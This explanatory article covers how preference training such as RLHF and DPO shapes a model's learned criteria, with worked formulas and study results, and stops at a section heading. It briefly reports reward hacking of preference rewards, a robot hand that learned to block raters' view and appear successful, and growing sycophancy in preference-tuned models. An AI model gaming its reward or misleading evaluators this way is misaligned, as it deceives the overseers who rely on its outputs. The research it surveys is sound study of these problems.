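# What preference feedback such as RLHF can and cannot control in a model's learned decision logic

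## What happens when a model is trained on human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones people picked. The method is appealing because nobody has a formula for a helpful reply or a fair summary, but people can often recognize one, even when they could not have written it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to "preference-based reinforcement learning", which two groups of researchers introduced independently in 2011. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized the present version in 2017, and the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2022 made it widely known.

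A language model builds text out of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible answer to a request some probability. The policy is the model under training, viewed as a rule that assigns these probabilities. It starts as a base model, which has learned from a large body of text how to continue a passage but has not been trained as an assistant. The introduction to Nathan Lambert's online textbook, RLHF Book, illustrates the difference. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives the right name and then continues with unrelated calendar entries. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full assistant training, answers in two sentences and stops. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, teaches the basic question-and-answer format. Training on human comparisons usually follows.

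Trainers usually fit a separate network, the reward model, to the human choices. It gives any answer a single score, and trainers use these scores to train the policy. Training therefore produces two learned objects, which are easy to confuse. A criterion here is any consideration that a reward model or policy responds to, such as accuracy, length or flattery. Decision logic is the internal computation that turns an input into an output, including which criteria count and how much. The reward model learns its criteria from the human choices, while the policy's decision logic comes from pretraining and then from training on the reward model's scores. Neither those criteria nor that decision logic necessarily matches the rater's reasons.

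### From the rater's click to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces the screen that Anthropic used in its early work. The rater chats with the model, receives two candidate replies, and marks the better one on an eight-point scale that does not allow ties. The rater can also add notes and rate the conversation as a whole. Hardly any of this information reaches the reward model, because Anthropic, like others, reduced the eight points to a binary signal. The resulting preference label records that a person, or a model standing in for one, chose one output over another for the same input.

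According to Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the course that goes with the book, Llama 2's developers tried to capture how strongly raters preferred one answer to another. They added a term to the training formula that required a wider gap in score when the preference was strong. They dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

In the lecture's sample pair, the request is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One reply names Rayleigh scattering and says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff", and physics. The rater picks the precise reply. The label shows only that the rater judged this reply better than the vague one, not that it is correct, since a label can also come from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

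To get from choices to scores, trainers need an assumption about how choices arise. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a ≻ b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here x is the request, a and b are two answers, and P(a ≻ b | x) is the probability that a rater who sees x prefers a to b. The number r(x, a) is the reward, or score, of answer a. The function exp is the exponential function, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and if a leads by one point the probability is 0.73, by two points 0.88, and by three points 0.95. Lambert treats this model of preferences as an approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

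The reward model itself is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer, which reads the network's state at the end of the answer and puts out a single number. Trainers adjust its weights (the numbers inside the network that training changes) to make the following loss small:

Reward-model loss = −E[log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))]

In this formula, a is the answer the rater chose, b is the one the rater rejected, log is the natural logarithm, and E is the average over all the labels. Suppose that before training the network scores the precise reply 0.2 and the vague one 0.4. It then gives the rater's choice, the precise reply, a probability of 0.45, for a loss of 0.80. The update raises the precise reply's score and lowers the vague one's, with a strength equal to the probability the network gave to the wrong ordering, here 0.55. Once the precise reply leads by two points,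 the loss is 0.13 and the strength 0.12, so labels the network already reproduces have little effect on it. The update changes every weight that helps distinguish the two texts. It doesn't depend on the rater's reason for the choice, and different criteria can fit the same labels.

One ambiguity in the scores is harmless. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a request changes neither the choices the Bradley–Terry model predicts nor the best policy for the training objective. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same request.

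### From the score to new probabilities

Next the policy writes answers to a stock of requests, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy's weights toward answers that score well. Without a brake, this process would carry the policy toward whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything the raters compared, where the scores are least trustworthy. So trainers add a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The policy's weights change so as to maximize

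E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x))

where y is an answer that the policy writes and E is now the average over requests and such answers. The policy under training is π, and π(y | x) is the probability it gives to answer y on request x; the dot stands for all possible answers at once. A frozen copy of the model from before this stage, π₀, serves as the reference. The KL term is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own answers to x, and the trainers also average it over requests. The positive number β sets the price of moving away from the start.

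A trainer cannot directly differentiate this quantity, because picking a token is a discrete step. Trainers usually sample answers and apply an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more probable and those of worse ones less probable, while limiting the size of each update. Each answer receives a single score, but *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the penalty is in practice applied to each token, as the log of the ratio between its new and old probability.

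The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers. It only makes the new probabilities add up to 1, so the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose the question about the sky has only three possible answers: a vague one that the starting model nearly always gives, an adequate one, and a precise one that it almost never gives.

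| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.70 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Adequate | 0.29 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Precise | 0.01 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

With β = 1, the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(3) ≈ 20.1. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20, and dividing each by their sum, 1.69, gives the fourth column. With β = 0.5, the exponents double, so the multipliers become 1, 7.4 and 403, and the precise answer becomes the most probable.

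In the middle case, β = 1, the precise answer becomes twelve times as likely as it was before training but is still the least likely of the three, even though the reward model ranks it first. Training has not failed, because this policy has the highest possible score once the penalty for moving away from π₀ is subtracted from the reward. It scores 0.52, compared with 0.32 for the starting policy, which has no penalty. A policy that always gave the precise answer would have a reward of 3 and a penalty of log(1/0.01), about 4.6, for a score of about −1.6. Someone who knew the reward model's criteria perfectly would therefore still need to know π₀ and β to predict what the policy will do.

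Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible text, so training only approaches the formula's solution. Even the exact solution would determine only the probabilities of outputs. Many internal computations could produce the same probabilities on the same requests, so the formula doesn't determine the policy's decision logic.

### Leaving out the reward model

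Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets from labels to policy in one step. They turned the solution round so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term Z(x) is the same for every answer to a request, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between answers, so Z(x) cancels. The table allows a check. At β = 1 the log ratio is 2.48 for the precise answer and 0.48 for the adequate one. The difference is 2, exactly the gap between their rewards. Putting the log ratios in place of the scores in the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

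DPO loss = −E[log σ(β log(π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)) − β log(π(b | x)/π₀(b | x)))]

As before, a is the chosen answer, b is the rejected one, and E is the average over labels. The KL constraint enters through π₀, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, so there is no separate penalty term. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is stronger the more the policy's log ratios favor the rejected answer. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO-based RLHF and matched or improved on it in summarization and single-turn dialogue.

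DPO puts the reward and the policy in one set of weights, but they are still different things. β log(π/π₀) acts as an implicit reward, and anyone with both models can compute it for a given answer. It measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, while the policy's decision logic also includes everything in π₀ that training didn't change. DPO also provides no separate reward network to examine. Kaufmann and colleagues list being able to evaluate a reward model in isolation as one benefit of the two-step method.

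### Where human comparisons stand in 2025 and 2026

For a while after ChatGPT's release, "RLHF" meant almost the same thing as "post-training", the work developers do on a model after pretraining. Lambert's introduction now describes RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether code passes its tests or a calculation is correct.

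*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open base model of 106 billion parameters in eight stages. The team began with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, software work and web search, and finished with RLHF. They put RLHF last because of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its trainers did not intend. A preference reward judges an open-ended objective and is easier to game than a test suite, so they gave the model the least time to exploit it. The RLHF stage improved responses to open-ended requests, which have no automatic checker. On the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark, the win rate rose from 38.6 to 53.0 percent in creative writing and from 83.1 to 89.1 percent on hard prompts. The team used open-source components and public data and commissioned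 no new human annotation, so even the RLHF stage involved no new human comparisons.

Other developers skip this stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that one language model was trained without it because every training prompt allowed an automatic check of correctness, and a reward model would only have added noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes preference tuning as often absent from reasoning and agent projects. Spending on training data also seems to be shifting away from human comparisons. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) quotes a product head at the data vendor Scale AI, who said reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. The work he describes is building simulated environments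 where models practise tasks, which is very different from asking people to choose between two replies.

When developers use comparisons, an AI model may choose the preferred response instead of a person. AI-written labels are cheap to produce in bulk, though *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may inherit the judging model's biases. It adds that production teams usually keep updating the labels, reward models and test prompts rather than running the pipeline only once. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

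Human comparisons are still used in training frontier models, along with other data, but their share is unknown. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, but doesn't give the number of choices they make or the weight those choices carry. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers synthetic data, user interactions and material created by vendors and professionals, and has no entry for comparisons. This omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't use them, because the form classifies data by source and comparisons could fall under several of its headings. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, cites a 404 Media report that OpenAI employs human "AI trainers" to test and improve its systems.

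### Influence, inspection and revision

Asking whether comparisons give people control over a model conflates three abilities: changing what the model learns (influence), seeing what it has learned (inspection), and correcting a chosen part of it (revision).

In the sky example, suppose a developer suspects that the reward model now gives higher scores to technical vocabulary for its own sake. Retraining it on new pairs in which a plain answer beats a jargon-filled one would be influence, and would probably shift the scores. Finding out whether vocabulary was raising the scores, and by how much, takes inspection. Removing the bonus for vocabulary without changing the credit for accuracy would be revision. Influence, inspection and revision each apply separately to the policy, which may have learned to favour jargon from the reward model, from its pretraining, or from both. Repairing the reward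 model does not by itself remove that tendency from the policy, which has to be trained again or changed directly.

The mechanism above plainly provides influence. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) offers a useful test for whether the rest is out of reach for RLHF or merely undeveloped. The survey, written when RLHF was the central method for fine-tuning large language models, calls a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF.

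"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" separates tractable problems from fundamental ones. It classes hurried raters' mistakes as tractable, along with raters' partial view of what they are judging. In one experiment it cites, people judged a robotic hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to an object instead of toward the object. The fundamental problems include that people can't evaluate hard tasks well. In one study the paper cites, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Another is that people can be misled, and a reward model trained on their approval will reward whatever wins it. According to a footnote, the distinction is soft and some cases are marginal.

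Those examples all concern label quality. Even if every label were right, it would still be difficult to inspect and revise the criteria a model learns. Casper and colleagues define RLHF as feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimization, and none of these steps displays or edits a learned criterion. By their test this limitation looks fundamental, and for fundamental problems they recommend avoiding RLHF or compensating with other safety measures. The boundary between fundamental problems and others is not sharp, though. A rater who gives a reason along with a choice is still giving feedback, and a reward model built to expose its criteria is still a reward model, so some inspection may be possible within RLHF.

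## What can comparisons change, and what do they leave as pretraining set it?

Human comparisons shaped the behavior of trained systems well before they were used to train chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a movement that is hard to reward with a hand-written formula. The researchers watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. After 900 choices, made in less than an hour, the robot could repeatedly backflip and land upright. A second simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 choices.

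The team also ran tasks with a built-in reward that they hid from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human choices worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 choices, the system improved on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

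This line of work had already shown two limits. First, raters had to keep supplying labels as the policy changed. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the start of training, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies never ended. Second, the reward model has to be able to represent what the raters care about. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes the same robot learning double backflips from 300 choices, with a reward model that took the history of the movement into account. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed because it could not count rotations.

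### From backflips to an assistant

InstructGPT brought the method to general-purpose language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 with supervised learning on roughly 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and optimized the fine-tuned model against it using PPO with a KL penalty.

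Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and to the same GPT-3 prompted with worked examples 71 percent of the time. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Part of this gain came from supervised fine-tuning, which alone improved on the prompted GPT-3. Training on comparisons improved the model further.

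The gains extended beyond the people who labeled the training data. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Reward models trained on four groups of raters predicted the choices of a fifth group with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for raters in the training groups. InstructGPT also followed some instructions in other languages and about code, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data.

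Other properties changed less. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, the rate of invented content fell from 41 to 21 percent. Toxic outputs fell by about a quarter, but only when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of social bias. Raters can see whether an answer follows the instruction in almost every pair, but a statistical tendency to link certain jobs with one gender rarely shows in a single pair. This may be part of the reason the same labels improved instruction following much more than they reduced bias.

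Newer work confirms that raters get more of what they reward, including traits they might not have asked for. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people consistently preferred models fine-tuned on preferences. Those models also wrote longer answers and were more sycophantic and relationship-seeking, and the same traits predicted higher ratings.

### Training a character

Developers now use preference training to shape an assistant's whole manner, a practice known as character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training* and applied it to three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They wrote 11 constitutions, each with about ten first-person statements describing a persona such as sarcastic, loving or misaligned. A larger teacher model answered prompts in character, and the student model being trained answered the same prompts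 without seeing the constitution. DPO then treated the teacher's answers as chosen and the student's as rejected. Nobody compared the two answers in a pair, because the model that wrote each answer determined its label. Finally, supervised fine-tuning trained the student on 12,000 texts in which it had described itself or talked with a copy of itself.

The new manner was fairly robust. The team appended instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally, then used a classifier to test whether the persona was still recognizable in the replies. Personas that came from a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) often reverted to a generic helpful assistant, while the trained ones were the most robust on average. In a harder test, the trained model had to continue a conversation after the original model had written the first turn. The classifier's F1 score, an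 accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.79 for Llama after DPO alone and 0.95 after the full procedure. For Qwen, the scores were 0.66 and 0.86. Some of the robustness therefore came from the self-descriptions rather than the preference pairs.

Retraining changed the style of Llama's answers more readily than their content. When asked where to buy steroids, the original model refused in one flat sentence. Five retrained versions also refused, but their styles were caring, sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic.

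Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits a model tends to adopt when it has a free choice. They offered it two traits at a time from a list of about 150, asked it to adopt one without naming it, and had another model guess which one the first had picked. The three models' trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution. So preference training aimed at a definite character can make different starting models more alike in the traits they adopt, at least on this measure. However, GLM 4.5 Air served as both teacher and judge, and Maiya and colleagues themselves warn of bias and circularity from model-based judging.

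Character training can also improve one trait while losing its earlier gains on another. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) follows OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b through synthetic documents, supervised fine-tuning and finally reinforcement learning on a constitution. The finished models almost always chose the cheeses and American companies that the constitution favored, which the original model rarely did. Lying on a set of factual questions fell during the first two stages, then returned almost to its original rate in the third. Results also depend on the starting model. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a Gemma model needed more than about 2 million tokens of training text before it improved, and results on Qwen were weaker. Neither experiment isolates the effect of comparisons, but both are reasons not to assume that instilling one trait brings the rest of a character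 with it.

### Why the starting model matters

The backflip robot began with random weights, so it learned the goal entirely from human choices, whereas a language model starts preference training with strong tendencies from pretraining. The ideal policy only reweights the starting model's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero, and a very rare answer needs a much higher reward than the others to become common.

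Suppose a model gives one answer half the time and another once in a million. For the two to become equally likely, the rare answer's reward must be higher by

β · log(0.5 / 0.000001) = β · log(500,000) ≈ 13.1β

where β is the price of moving away from the starting model. With β = 1 the lead is 13.1 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead that large means that raters would pick the other answer about once in 500,000 comparisons, and no ordinary set of labels could establish that. With β = 0.1 the lead is only 1.3 points, which corresponds to raters preferring the rare answer 79 percent of the time. How firmly the starting model holds on thus depends heavily on a number the developer chooses.

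A more practical obstacle remains even with a lower β, because the reward model can't reward an answer that the policy never writes. InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning set had 31,000 prompts. If a policy writes one answer to each, a kind of answer with a one-in-a-million chance on each prompt has about a 3 percent chance of appearing at all.

There are ways around this. Many outputs share the same weights, so an update can also raise the probability of an answer the policy has not yet written, and later rounds can build on that. DPO can also learn from text the policy would hardly ever write, as it did from the teacher's answers in Maiya and colleagues' experiment. They added a loss term that directly raised the probability of the chosen answers, so that stage was partly imitation.

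Developers often want training to keep a model close to its starting point. During InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, performance fell on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this decline by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text, and raters liked the resulting model about as much as the version trained without them. But a penalty on distance from the starting model tends to preserve all its behaviors, good or bad, unless the reward for changing them outweighs the penalty.

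*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tests whether repeated preference training makes a trait stronger with each cycle. In one version, each cycle of DPO restarted from the same initial model, to imitate users or reward models that come to favor outputs expressing the trait more strongly. In two setups, one of them for misanthropy, the trait did not rise significantly above its initial level. Enlarging the dataset to 600 examples per cycle made little difference. Because 600 examples is still very little data, the result is better evidence about slow drift than about a deliberate campaign to change a model.

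### Values the reward model inherits

The KL penalty is only one way pretraining affects the finished policy. The reward model is built from a language model and may also carry that model's biases into the scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

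They used 54 prompts that ask for a single word. Half were variants of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked for the worst thing. For each prompt, they ranked words by the score a reward model gave each one as an answer. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

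On the positive prompts, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher than the Llama models did. On the negative prompts the pattern reversed, as it should if the scores track value and not just familiarity with the words. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages in units of the spread) of 0.40 to 0.43. They were also relative, since both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of 5 and 0 for the Gemma models and 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama models.

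Public reward models differ in their training data as well as in the base models they were built from, so either could explain the gap between them. To find its source, Christian and colleagues looked at the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The probabilities these models gave to agency and communion words showed the same split, in both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions. The team then treated the difference between a Llama and a Gemma model as a reward, much as DPO derives a reward from the difference between a policy and its starting point. With Gemma as the starting point, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned models from the two families. The gap between the two words generally grew with model size.

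The most direct evidence comes from reward models that the team trained itself, using the same labels and settings for the Llama and Gemma families. On a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the families was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved versions, and stabilized about a third of the way through training without ever closing. With another dataset, the team varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs and needed roughly 100,000 to mitigate the gap.

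That number is specific to these two models and these two values. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned toward communion even more than those built on Gemma, and their gap with the other two families remained at the largest amount of data. Two public reward models from another group, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a training method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text. That method may have preserved the model's leanings too, so we can't tell from this case what that much data would do under ordinary training.

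By industrial standards, 100,000 pairs is a small dataset. InstructGPT's rankings contained at least 198,000, though pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. The experiments establish that general-purpose preference data is a slow and unreliable way to remove a leaning it doesn't specifically address. Nobody in these experiments wrote labels to balance agency against communion, and such labels might work much faster. The convergence that Maiya and colleagues found suggests they would, though that study trained policies on a different set of traits.

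The method is also limited by its reliance on one-word answers. Single words let researchers score every candidate instead of sampling a few, but few real requests resemble the prompts. Christian and colleagues point to earlier work in which answers of up to nine tokens showed similar patterns, but call this preliminary. They also studied only the reward model. A policy trained on its scores would presumably absorb some of the preference for "freedom" or "love", but it is unknown how much would show in a page of advice.

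### The same pattern in the policy

In a separate study, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found something similar in policies. They gave models short scenes in which, for example, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. They told the model the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and had it choose among eight phrases, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". People who want to be both honest and kind tend to describe a one-star cake as "not amazing".

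To turn such choices into numbers, the researchers fitted an existing psychological model of polite speech. It gives each phrase u a total utility when the true opinion is s:

U(u, s) = ω_inf · U_inf(u, s) + ω_soc · U_soc(u) + ω_pre · U_pre(u)

U_inf is high when a listener could work out the true opinion from the phrase. U_soc is high when the phrase leaves the listener with a favorable impression of their own work, and U_pre is high when the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The three ω are weights, and the probability of choosing a phrase rises exponentially with its total utility. A separate number, φ, describes the projected balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information.

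Murthy and colleagues trained every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two preference datasets and two methods (DPO and PPO), and repeatedly estimated the models' weights on information and kindness during training. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. As expected, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels led to more weight on kindness than UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that stresses truthfulness and following instructions. But Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama with either dataset and either method, so training on the same preference data did not make the two models converge.

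PPO was a partial exception, with φ ending near 0.7 for all four combinations of model and data. Under DPO, Qwen's φ went almost to 1, while Llama's stayed lower. The PPO runs all used the same reward model, which may explain why they agreed. Training lasted only one pass through the data, so the models might have converged later.

Comparisons between Llama, Gemma and Qwen don't isolate the effect of pretraining text, because the models also differ in architecture and, for the instruction-tuned versions, in post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changes the pretraining text itself. It compares four models that were trained on different material about how AI systems behave and then went through identical post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs, about 26,000 of them concerning safety. The models trained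 on favorable accounts of AI remained more aligned than the baselines afterward, even though the preference data at least partly addressed the behavior in question.

The timing of feedback also seems to matter. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) compares feedback throughout pretraining with feedback only during later fine-tuning. Feedback during pretraining was two to three times as effective at keeping personal information out of a model's text as fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Most developers who use someone else's base model can't add feedback during pretraining.

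### Racial bias that nobody labeled

An earlier test concerned racial bias, where a model's explicit statements can differ from its less visible associations. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels with DPO, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). ORPO, like DPO, learns directly from preference pairs, while RLOO is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model.

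They measured covert bias with a technique from sociolinguistics. The model reads a tweet in African American English or in Standard American English and then completes a sentence such as "The person is ...". For pairs of tweets with the same meaning, the association score of a trait t is the average of

log [P(t | African American English) / P(t | Standard American English)]

A score of zero means dialect makes no difference. The prompts for overt bias use words such as "Black" and "White" in place of the tweets. The table gives average covert scores for unfavorable, neutral and favorable traits, combining tweets matched in meaning with unmatched ones. It also gives the average reward that a separate reward model gave to each model's answers.

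| Model | Unfavorable traits | Neutral traits | Favorable traits | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.353 | −0.025 | 0.230 | 0.062 |
| With DPO | 0.551 | −0.031 | 0.238 | 0.071 |
| With ORPO | 0.606 | 0.070 | 0.371 | 0.062 |
| With RLOO | 0.426 | 0.003 | 0.281 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (Meta's own version) | 0.152 | −0.146 | −0.029 | 0.095 |

The original model associated both very bad and very good traits with African American English, and neutral ones slightly with Standard American English. All three methods kept this pattern, so Barnhart and colleagues conclude that covert bias hardly changed, while overt bias was easier to change. However, "hardly changed" somewhat understates how much covert bias worsened. The original score of 0.353 for unfavorable traits means that they were about 1.4 times as probable after African American English as after Standard American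 English, and DPO raised this ratio to about 1.7. DPO also moved the score for prestigious occupations from an almost neutral −0.055 to −0.344, associating them more with speakers of Standard American English. An earlier workshop abstract of *Aligning to What?* reported more strongly that in most cases training worsened both kinds of bias or left them relatively unchanged.

The experiment is weak evidence that preference training cannot reduce covert bias. ORPO and RLOO barely raised the average reward, so the models had hardly learned even the preferences in the labels. The team trained small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights, and the labels had nothing to do with dialect. Meta's Instruct version, which had much more extensive post-training, showed a flatter pattern. But it also associated most traits with Standard American English, which Barnhart and colleagues regard as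 a new bias replacing the old one.

When the team translated about 75,000 examples into African American English, the neglected dialect, and trained on those, the model's associations with both good and bad traits shifted toward that dialect. Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the model change less. On tweets matched in meaning, trait scores changed by an average of 0.053 with it and 0.175 without it.

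Supervised fine-tuning can also bring out a bias that the pretrained model rarely shows. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measures how often a misleading cue in the prompt, such as the user's own opinion, changes a model's answer to a question it can answer correctly. In one family of models with published intermediate stages, the base model followed the cue in 5.3 percent of such cases, and the model after supervised fine-tuning followed it in 57.7 percent. No later stage changed the rate as much. A developer who finds such a bias in a finished model therefore can't attribute it to pretraining or to the comparisons without testing the intermediate versions.

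## How much does a choice between two answers reveal about its reason?

A model's starting point can affect the result of training partly because preference labels rarely single out one criterion. When several criteria would produce the same choices, something other than those choices must determine which one the model learns.

Suppose a reward model scores answers on only two features:

score = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · length

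In every training pair, one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and raters pick that answer 88 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, which here is w₁ + w₂, the sum of the weights on accuracy and length. Since σ(2) ≈ 0.88, any two weights that add up to 2 fit the labels equally well. The weights (2, 0) reward only accuracy, (0, 2) reward only length, and (1, 1) reward both. All three give the same predictions on new pairs of the same kind, so testing on such pairs can't show which weights the model learned.

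Comparing a short accurate answer with a long inaccurate one distinguishes a preference for accuracy from a preference for length, because the gap in favor of the accurate answer is w₁ − w₂, where w₁ is the weight on accuracy and w₂ is the weight on length.

| Weights on accuracy and length | Chance of picking the longer, more accurate answer (training pairs) | Chance of picking a short accurate answer over a long inaccurate one |
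|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Training will still settle on one pair of weights. Developers often add a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights to stop them from growing too large. That sum is 4 for (2, 0) and for (0, 2) but only 2 for (1, 1), so the penalty selects (1, 1). A penalty on the plain sum of the weights would leave all three tied. With no penalty, the result depends on where training starts. The two answers in each pair differ by the same amount on both features, so every update moves both weights equally and the difference between the weights never changes. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while training that starts at (0, 1) ends at (0.5, 1.5) and gives the short accurate answer only a 27 percent chance. The raters' labels are the same in every case. Christian and colleagues found the same effect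 at a larger scale, in reward models that kept the value leanings of their base models.

Pairs that set a short accurate answer against a long inaccurate one would determine both weights. If raters pick the accurate answer 88 percent of the time, then w₁ − w₂ = 2, and together with w₁ + w₂ = 2 this leaves only (2, 0). Twenty such pairs would usually be enough to rule out (1, 1), which predicts that raters will choose the accurate answer about 10 times, while (2, 0) predicts about 18.

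In real data the overlap between two features is rarely perfect, but separating pairs can still be scarce. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) works out how scarce for two normally distributed qualities with correlation ρ. They favor different answers in a share of pairs equal to

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

Two normally distributed features favor different answers in a third of pairs when their correlation is 0.5, in 14 percent at 0.9 and in under 5 percent at 0.99. At high correlations, the fitted weights therefore depend on a small part of the data, and a few odd labels can change them a lot.

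If raters' choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, enough labels would determine the weights. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, assume only that preferences depend on the genuine features, and describe two ways a spurious feature can keep its weight even with unlimited data. The preferred answers may have more of the spurious feature on average, or it may correlate with a genuine feature and gain some of that feature's predictive power. Both depend on how the pairs were drawn, so more pairs from the same source don't remove the problem.

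### Accurate reward models that train failing robots

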